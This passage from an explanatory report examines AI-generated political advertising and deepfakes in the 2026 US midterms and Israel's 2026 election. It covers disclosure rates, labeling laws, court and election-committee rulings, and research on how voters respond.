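Minnesota's law is harsher than any of these. It criminalizes knowingly sharing a deepfake within 90 days of an election to harm a candidate or influence the result, and a label is no defense. Two court decisions have left the law in force so far, but neither establishes that it is constitutional. In February 2026 a federal appeals court refused to suspend it because the state legislator challenging it had waited 16 months to ask, as Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026)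 reported. A judge also rejected X's argument that Section 230 overrides the law, but that ruling did not address free speech, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

### Most of the ads had no label

In its September release, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), the Wesleyan Media Project found that 69% of the 164 ads it had identified had no AI disclaimer. Those ads accounted for 78% of the spending. Gil reported that by mid-October only 27% of 220 ads had a disclaimer.

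The share of ads with a disclaimer fell from 31% to 27%. The number of labeled ads rose from about 51 to about 59 while the whole list grew by 56, so only about one in seven of the additional ads was labeled. Campaigns may have become less willing to disclose their use of AI, or the researchers may have become better at spotting ads that didn't disclose it. Unlabeled ads also cost more to show, averaging about $550,000 each in September, compared with roughly $345,000 for labeled ones.

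The true rate of disclosure was probably below 27%, because labeled ads are the easiest for the researchers to find.

But running an AI ad without a label often broke no law. About 20 states required no label, and many state laws covered only deceptive depictions of real people in the last weeks before an election. Even where a law applied, campaigns could disagree about whether it covered satire. In August New York's Democratic Party filed a complaint against Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, accusing him of failing to disclose deceptive AI content. His campaign replied that satirical ads don't need a label. Many attack ads exaggerate for comic effect, so a broad satire exemption could exclude many of the ads the law was meant to regulate.

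With so few AI ads labeled, viewers can't learn much from a missing label. If 3% of political ads use AI and 27% of those are labeled, an unlabeled ad has a 2.2% chance of containing AI, which is hardly different from the 3% chance for any political ad. A voter who assumes that every unlabeled ad is real may be worse off than one who has never heard of the labels.

### Why a campaign would leave the label off

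The experiments on disclaimers give campaigns a good reason to leave disclaimers out. In the New York University test described earlier, labeled attack ads hurt their sponsors more than their targets. A sponsor who obeys the law may therefore pay for an ad that helps the opponent. Omitting the label preserves any benefit from the ad, and any penalty will probably come after the election.

The effect is also unfair to harmless uses. California requires the same wording from committees whether they generated a shot of a wheat field or invented an opponent's confession. If viewers react mainly to the words "artificial intelligence", the label hurts both campaigns equally. A campaign that wants a wheat field can avoid the label by buying stock footage, but one that wants a fake confession needs AI, so it has more reason to hide the label or leave it off. In the consultants' study, disclaimers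 made viewers suspicious even of ads without AI, which suggests that honest advertisers may lose some trust too.

The penalty may be smaller in a real race, because the New York University test used fictional candidates and most voters in a Senate race have already chosen a party. Jungherr and colleagues found that partisans did not think less of their own side after reading about its deceptive use of AI. But campaigns act on the penalty they expect, and few would volunteer to test it in a real race.

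One solution is to require a label only when an ad realistically shows a real person doing or saying something they never did or said. Deepfakes of politicians would need a label, but an AI-generated wheat field would not. Any loss of trust caused by the labels would then mostly affect the ads that people object to.

### Restraint without a law

Most Democrats avoided AI-generated ads even though no law required them to. Travis Ridout of the Wesleyan Media Project told The New York Times that Democrats face "more reputational risk" when they use a technology they want to regulate. Talarico made avoiding AI a selling point, ending one of his ads with the words "Made by humans. Not AI." That was a fairly safe choice, because 85% of Americans in a March Marist survey cited by FiftyPlusOne expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms.

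Restraint based on principle alone would be fragile. Suppose a synthetic attack gains half a point for a party that uses it alone, and the effects cancel out if both parties use it. Each party is then better off using it, whatever the other does. If both do, neither gains an advantage and voters see twice as many fakes. An agreement to stop would last only if someone could punish the party that broke it.

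In 2026, by contrast, many Democrats thought the ads would lose them votes, so the party needed no agreement to hold back. Its restraint will last as long as that belief does, and nobody has good evidence that the belief is correct. Democrats could quickly change their minds if private experiments before 2028 show that AI attack ads work, or if AI becomes more popular. Some sponsors on their side already used AI in 2026.

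A norm against AI-generated footage of opponents would probably last longer than a norm against any use of AI in campaign ads. Cheap AI-generated stock footage is tempting to any campaign short of money, and hardly anybody would notice it. Fake footage of an opponent is conspicuous, and most Americans in Jungherr's survey thought using it broke the rules of fair campaigning. The consultants' trade association also condemned deceptive deepfakes in 2023 as contrary to its code of ethics, but campaigns can hire consultants who aren't members.

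Platforms can do more than a trade association. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube have their own disclosure rules for political ads, according to Wiley Rein. A private company can require a label that a state could not, because the First Amendment limits governments. But these rules cover paid ads, not videos like Charles Curran's that spread as ordinary posts. Each platform's rules also apply only on that platform. Rumble, a video site that joined the lawsuit against California, does not police its users' political speech unless they break its general rules, for example by promoting racism or violence.

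### Labels, narrow bans or no new law

Labels are the mildest kind of regulation, since the sponsor can still run the ad. American viewers are used to seeing who paid for a political ad. The Supreme Court upheld that kind of disclaimer in *Citizens United*, the 2010 decision that opponents of California's law quote in defense of free speech. A short AI label on paid ads has a better chance in court than one that fills the screen of a satirical video. But a label does not correct a dubious claim, such as the one about police funding in Michael Lee's labeled ad.

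Mendez suggested narrower laws that might survive. California could ban false statements about the time, place or manner of voting, or falsehoods that actually intimidate voters or interfere with voting. It could also allow only harmed candidates to sue. A law against lying about how to vote would cover a call like the one in New Hampshire, and officials could enforce it without judging political opinions. But no one has confirmed a deepfake of that kind from the final weeks of the 2026 campaign, and the ban would not have covered any of the deepfakes of Talarico. It might also add little to existing law, since Hawaii, for example, already prohibited knowingly publishing false information about when and where to vote.

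Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, argued for answering fakes with more speech. Writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, he welcomed the Hawaii ruling and pointed out that cartoonists have mocked American politicians since George Washington. Christopher Lucas, an expert for opponents of the California law, told the court that deepfakes have small or statistically insignificant effects compared with false text. He argued that a ban might even mislead voters, because they could start to trust everything that remained online. Lucas testified for one side, but the results of the Irish experiment with homemade fakes were consistent with his testimony.

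This position is weakest when there is little time to respond. Calvert quotes the doctrine's classic statement, from a 1920s Supreme Court case, which recommends more speech "if there be time" to expose the falsehood. A campaign that releases a fake on the last weekend leaves almost no time, and fact-checks did not fully repair the damage in the study that Petrova summarized. Defamation law is even slower, and even the urgent request in Montana took two months from the motion to the judge's order.

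## Israel's election a week earlier, and other views from abroad

Israel voted on 27 October 2026, a week before the American midterms, and its campaigns had to follow a single national rule on labeling AI content. Israelis vote for party lists, not individual candidates. The two main contenders for prime minister were Benjamin Netanyahu, who leads the right-wing Likud party, and Gadi Eisenkot, a former military chief of staff who leads the Yashar party.

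Yuval Einhorn (2026) published the main Israeli retrospective in the business daily Globes on 2 November, under a Hebrew title that means *The first AI elections are over. What did we learn from them?* The title refers to Israel's own election. The article appeared the day before Americans voted, so it is not evidence about the midterms.

### More posts did not always bring more attention

Einhorn wrote that the parties had used AI-made pictures and videos to compete for space in people's feeds, and that those that published more did not always get a bigger response. The article was the last in a series that Globes ran with "This is AI", a monitoring project led by Anat Ben-David of the Open University of Israel. Weisberg had introduced the project to Globes readers in August, with a picture of Eisenkot and another party leader, Avigdor Liberman, riding a Trojan horse.

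Calcalist's *1,097 AI posts and counting* counted any post by a party or politician that had an AI component, even if AI had supplied only the background graphics for a real interview. The team collected posts from Facebook, Instagram, X and TikTok and looked for a notice from the publisher, a label from the platform or a watermark from the AI tool. If it found none of these, it ran the post through AI-detection software, and people reviewed the results.

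In its first weeks, starting on 28 July, the project found AI in 1,097 of 8,611 posts, or 12.7%. Likud politicians published 773 of these, about 70%. The Democrats, a left-wing party, had the next most with 56, and Eisenkot's party had 38. Kennedy (2026) reported in *Inside the world's first 'AI election'*, for the British broadcaster Channel 4 News, that by election day the team had analyzed more than 50,000 posts and found AI in almost 15% of them. For Likud's own posts, the figure was just under a third. If the party still accounted for about 70% of all the AI posts, the other parties used AI in only about 7% of theirs.

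Kennedy wrote that these posts contained "deepfakes", which is wrong if the team was still counting every post with any AI component. Many were probably more like the retouched photograph of Netanyahu with a podcast host that Calcalist described.

The early figures suggest that more posts might not bring more attention, partly because reach depends on who posts them. Four Likud politicians, Ariel Kallner, Hanoch Milwidsky, Dudi Amsalem and Avihai Boaron, had published 385 of the party's 773 AI posts. Calcalist attributed Likud's large total partly to its upcoming primaries, in which candidates with little money were promoting themselves. Kallner alone posted 179, but he probably reached fewer people than the prime minister, who posted 20.

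Small parties had similar reasons to use AI. In a September column, *The answer to the electoral threshold*, Einhorn reported that they were rushing to adopt it. A party must win a minimum share of the vote to get any seats, so one close to that threshold may think cheap videos are worth trying.

Ifigenia Moutzi, a disinformation researcher, analyzed Israeli election posts from early October for Channel 4 and found that AI content got nearly three times as many likes as other content. This finding and Einhorn's can both be right, though they seem to conflict, because Moutzi compared posts and Einhorn compared publishers. Neither finding shows that using AI made a post more popular.

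Netanyahu has a huge following and used AI in more than a quarter of his posts, which could account for some of Moutzi's result. Suppose a party leader gets 10,000 likes per post and uses AI in 25 of 100 posts, while backbenchers get 500 likes per post and use AI in 100 of 1,000. Even if AI makes no difference to anyone's likes, the average AI post gets 2,400 and the average ordinary post about 1,230. A fairer test would compare AI and ordinary posts from the same account.

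Politicians also seem to have directed much of their AI content at older audiences. Facebook had the largest share of the AI posts in Calcalist's figures, at 32%, and TikTok the smallest, at 18%. Einhorn's October column, *Where are the parties aiming their AI campaigns?*, also reported that the content was not aimed mainly at young people on TikTok. The pattern may only reflect where Israeli politicians post most often.

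### What campaigns had to label from 26 July

In December 2025, Jewish Insider's *Experts raise red flags over AI's potential to disrupt Israel's next election* reported concern about the lack of regulation. Noam Sohlberg, the Supreme Court justice who chaired the Central Elections Committee, responded with temporary rules for campaign material first published on or after 26 July.

According to The Yeshiva World's *AI ELECTION RULES*, publishers had to label an AI depiction of a person, place, event, document or object only if it was created or substantially altered in a way that could lead people to mistake it for authentic documentation. For example, they would have to label a depiction of Eisenkot at a meeting that never happened, but not one of him on a Trojan horse.

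The form of the label depended on the medium:

- In pictures and printed material, it had to be prominent and readable. IsraelInfo (2026), a Russian-language news site, gave the minimum size as 5% of the height of the content.
- In video, it had to stay on the screen for as long as the altered material did.
- In audio, listeners had to hear it at the beginning and the end.

The label also had to be in the same language as the material, and responsibility lay with whoever published it.

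The Israeli rule has the same requirements for audio as the Hawaii law that a judge struck down in January, but it covers fake documents and fake crowds as well as invented words and actions. It applies even when there is no risk of harm. It needs no exemption for satire, because an obvious joke cannot be mistaken for documentation.

This leaves out some of the most popular content. Kennedy described a video in which Eisenkot, as a Grand Theft Auto character, steals votes from right-wing politicians and delivers them to prominent Arab figures. In another, Eisenkot holds a baby with the face of Mansour Abbas, the leader of the Arab party Ra'am. Both videos suggest that a vote for Eisenkot is a vote for Arab politicians. Neither would need a label, since nobody could mistake either one for real footage.

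### Sohlberg's orders did not depend on missing labels

On the day the rules took effect, Sohlberg ordered Finance Minister Bezalel Smotrich and his Religious Zionism party to delete an AI-generated video. It showed a figure resembling Eisenkot shaking hands with Mahmoud Abbas, the head of the Palestinian Authority, before Mansour Abbas joined them. Maariv's *A new era in election propaganda* treated the decision as a turning point, and Israel National News (2026) called it a precedent.

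Sohlberg based the ruling on an existing ban on unfair interference in election propaganda, not on the new labeling rule. The new rule exempted older material, and the video was at least a month old, since an OECD incident report (2026) about the petition against it is dated 26 June. He found that the video showed events that had never occurred and gave a false impression of political ties between Eisenkot and Mansour Abbas.

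Smotrich's video had a notice that it had been edited with AI. Sohlberg decided that this was not enough because Facebook users might well miss it. Ettinger (2026) reported in *Drawing a red line* that the notice came at the end of the video. A label that stayed on screen throughout would have met that objection, but the video would still have shown a meeting that never took place. It is therefore unclear whether a party that fully follows the labeling rule could still be ordered to delete its video.

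Sohlberg had used his powers against AI content before any labeling rule existed. IsraelInfo reported that in February he ordered Likud to remove an AI-generated picture of the opposition politicians Naftali Bennett and Yair Lapid celebrating with the leaders of Arab parties. He also awarded Bennett's party 8,500 shekels (a few thousand dollars).

Eisenkot's party also lost a case. The news site Walla (2026) reported that on 6 August Sohlberg accepted a petition from Likud and ordered the removal of an AI video with figures of soldiers. Kikar HaShabbat (2026), an ultra-Orthodox news site, explained that the video used soldiers for political purposes and that it made no difference that AI had generated them, so an AI label would not have helped the party.

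Einhorn's columns mention further removals. At the end of August, *No budget for the election campaign?* reported that two videos suspected of using AI had reached the Committee and were no longer online. The September column said that Lapid and Yair Golan, the leader of the Democrats, had been forced to take down posts. Enforcement therefore affected both the government and the opposition.

But enforcement by petition is slow. The Smotrich case took at least a month. Five days after the decision, an editorial in The Jerusalem Post, *Israel must enforce its new election rules for the age of AI*, welcomed the labels but argued that a ruling is meaningless if it comes weeks after a fake has reached hundreds of thousands of voters. It also called for penalties large enough to deter parties, which may decide that breaking the rule is worth it if they only have to delete a video that has already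 gone viral. It argued that parties should be responsible for content that supporters distribute on their behalf, as well as for their official accounts.

Some of the worst material raised problems that labels can't solve. On 20 July Netanyahu posted a video in which Eisenkot runs with open arms towards a young man who represents Israeli unity, then turns away to embrace Mansour Abbas. Ynetnews' *Netanyahu AI video sparks outrage over figure resembling Eisenkot's fallen son* reported that many viewers thought the young man looked like Gal Eisenkot, who was killed fighting in Gaza. Likud denied intending any resemblance and replaced him with a woman. A label would not have made people less angry, because they were angry at the video's cruelty.

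It is much harder to tell how many campaigns obeyed the labeling rule, because the figures from Calcalist and Kennedy measure only the use of AI. To measure compliance, researchers would have to identify the posts that could pass for real documentation and check how many were properly labeled. Ben-David's team recorded publishers' notices as part of its identification process, so its database would be a good place to start.

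### Election-day rumors and fake accounts

FakeReporter, a group that investigates disinformation, produced the other substantial Israeli assessment after the vote. It found that false and misleading posts on election day had drawn more than three million views. ynet (2026) reported the findings on 28 October in an article whose Hebrew title begins "Queues that never were".

Netanyahu's account was responsible for most of them. He shared a report from Channel 14, a pro-government broadcaster, about unusual crowding at polling stations in Arab communities. The report came with a picture that appeared to show masses of voters in the town of Sakhnin. FakeReporter concluded that the picture was AI-generated. Members of the governing coalition spread the post, which alone got more than two million views.

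Netanyahu had spread the same message without a fake picture on election day in 2015, when he warned supporters that Arab voters were going to the polls "in droves". It is hard to know how much the picture added in 2026. The labeling rule was clearly meant for material like a realistic image of an invented crowd, although a politician who shares a broadcaster's report might argue that he was passing on news rather than publishing campaign material.

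Several other falsehoods did not need AI. An anonymous Telegram channel with 123,000 followers claimed that senior Ra'am figures had brought a truck with eight million shekels in cash to hand out to voters. Netanyahu shared a Channel 14 report that somebody had spoiled ballot slips for right-wing parties, with a photograph of a crumpled slip. Because the Central Elections Committee runs the election, it could answer that rumor with authority, and it quickly replied that it had found no evidence of systematic damage.

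ynet also reported that FakeReporter suspected Iranian involvement in some of the activity. The Jerusalem Post had heard from senior security officials in July that Turkey was trying to influence the election through social media, but they did not identify any accounts or say whether the Turkish government was directing them. Such claims are difficult for outsiders to check. The State Comptroller of Israel (2026) found that, as of March, the country had no comprehensive policy on foreign digital influence and no authority in charge of the response.

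Before the election, FakeReporter had found the network of more than 100 fictitious Instagram profiles that supported Itamar Ben Gvir. The network's targets included Smotrich, the retired general Ofer Winter and Channel 14, all on the right, so its operators may have been trying to win votes from other right-wing parties more than from the opposition. The investigators also noticed similarities to an earlier network. Blizovsky cautioned that none of this proves Ben Gvir's party ran the accounts. A supporter could have run them, or someone who wanted to embarrass Ben Gvir. Establishing who paid would take financial records, internal messages or a confession.

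### Asking a chatbot which party to choose

Kennedy reported that a quarter of Israelis were considering or intending to use chatbots to decide how to vote. The figure comes from an Israel Internet Association survey of 1,005 people. According to Calcalist's *AI Enters the Israeli Election*, the survey asked about using AI tools "or another online service", which could include a website that matches people's opinions with party platforms. The share considering a chatbot was therefore probably below a quarter, and the share who let one influence their choice was presumably lower.

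People who did ask may have received different advice depending on the app. Two days before the vote, *Just before the ballot box* (Kahan, 2026) described giving the same political views to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and asking each which party to choose. Their recommendations differed, and Kahan found the chatbots easy to confuse. A few conversations can't show how often this happens, but disagreement is not surprising with so many parties. Someone who is right-wing on security and left-wing on the economy could reasonably get different answers depending on how much weight a chatbot gives each subject.

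Chatbots may be more useful for learning facts. Blizovsky described a British study, published in October, in which Lennart Luettgau and colleagues estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used chatbots to look for information relevant to their vote around the 2024 election. In experiments with 2,858 people, those who researched political topics with a chatbot learned about as much as those who used Google, and usually finished sooner. The participants had defined tasks with checkable answers, unlike people who ask an app to pick a party.

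In the Israeli survey, 71% of respondents also said they had encountered fake news about the election often or occasionally, and 48% said the same about AI used to harm or defame someone. The fake news figures were similar on the right, in the center and on the left. These answers only reflect what people believe they have seen, because some will have mistaken real stories for fake ones, and those who were fooled would not have known to report it.

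### Little foreign comment on the midterms

Commentators outside the United States seem to have written little about AI in the midterms. The most substantial pieces appeared before the vote on 3 November, so they covered the campaign but not the result.

Blizovsky discussed the American ads on 14 October, mainly to warn Israeli readers not to treat the number of ads as a measure of persuasion. Dale Leal, in El País on 24 October, also left the ads' electoral effect open, but called the spending on AI ads a drop in the bucket and cited an AdImpact estimate that total campaign ad spending had passed $10 billion. The $187 million that the Wesleyan researchers had identified by the end of October was less than 2% of that total.

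Foreign observers were more interested in Israel's election than in the US midterms. A 29 September article in the Hindustan Times (2026) urged governments and voters elsewhere to watch how AI was affecting the Israeli campaign. Kennedy reported that people were calling Israel's election, held seven days before the midterms, the world's first AI election.

### What a labeling duty changed

The Wesleyan team in the US counted paid ads and what sponsors spent to show them, while the Open University team in Israel counted posts on politicians' own accounts. Israel's 15% and America's 2% or 3% are therefore not comparable.

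Both teams measured which political camps produced the AI content, and in both countries one side produced most of it. Republicans and their allies sponsored 82% of the American ads, and Likud published about 70% of the Israeli posts in the early count. Both were in government, which might have made their use of AI seem more normal, but two countries are far too few to establish a pattern. The primaries also explain part of the Likud figure.

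Comparing how often AI content was labeled would be more useful, but it isn't possible yet. In the United States, 27% of the AI ads found by mid-October had a disclaimer. Even if someone calculated the equivalent percentage from the Israeli database, it could be misleading, because some posts may not be realistic enough to need a label. If a fifth of the Israeli AI posts needed one and all of those had it, only 20% of the posts in the database would be labeled, less than in the United States despite perfect compliance.

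There is also no good measurement from before the rule, because the Open University's count starts on 28 July, two days after the rule took effect. AI content made up 3.4% of posts that day and reached 19.8% on the busiest day of the early count, so the duty to label did not stop politicians from using AI. The duty was meant only to let voters know when realistic material was fake, and nobody seems to have tested whether it did. The Committee itself told Channel 4 that even labeled fakes can leave a lasting impression, which fits the experiments in which deepfakes damaged politicians even though viewers knew they were fake.

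The rule may have reduced deceptive fakes without adding many labels. A campaign can avoid putting a warning on its video by making the scene obviously unreal, for example by showing a baby with a politician's face or a video game character. But Netanyahu and Eisenkot were already exchanging mocking AI videos in May, so campaigns may have just liked that style. Researchers could find out by collecting the parties' posts from May to July and checking whether realistic fakes became less common after 26 July.
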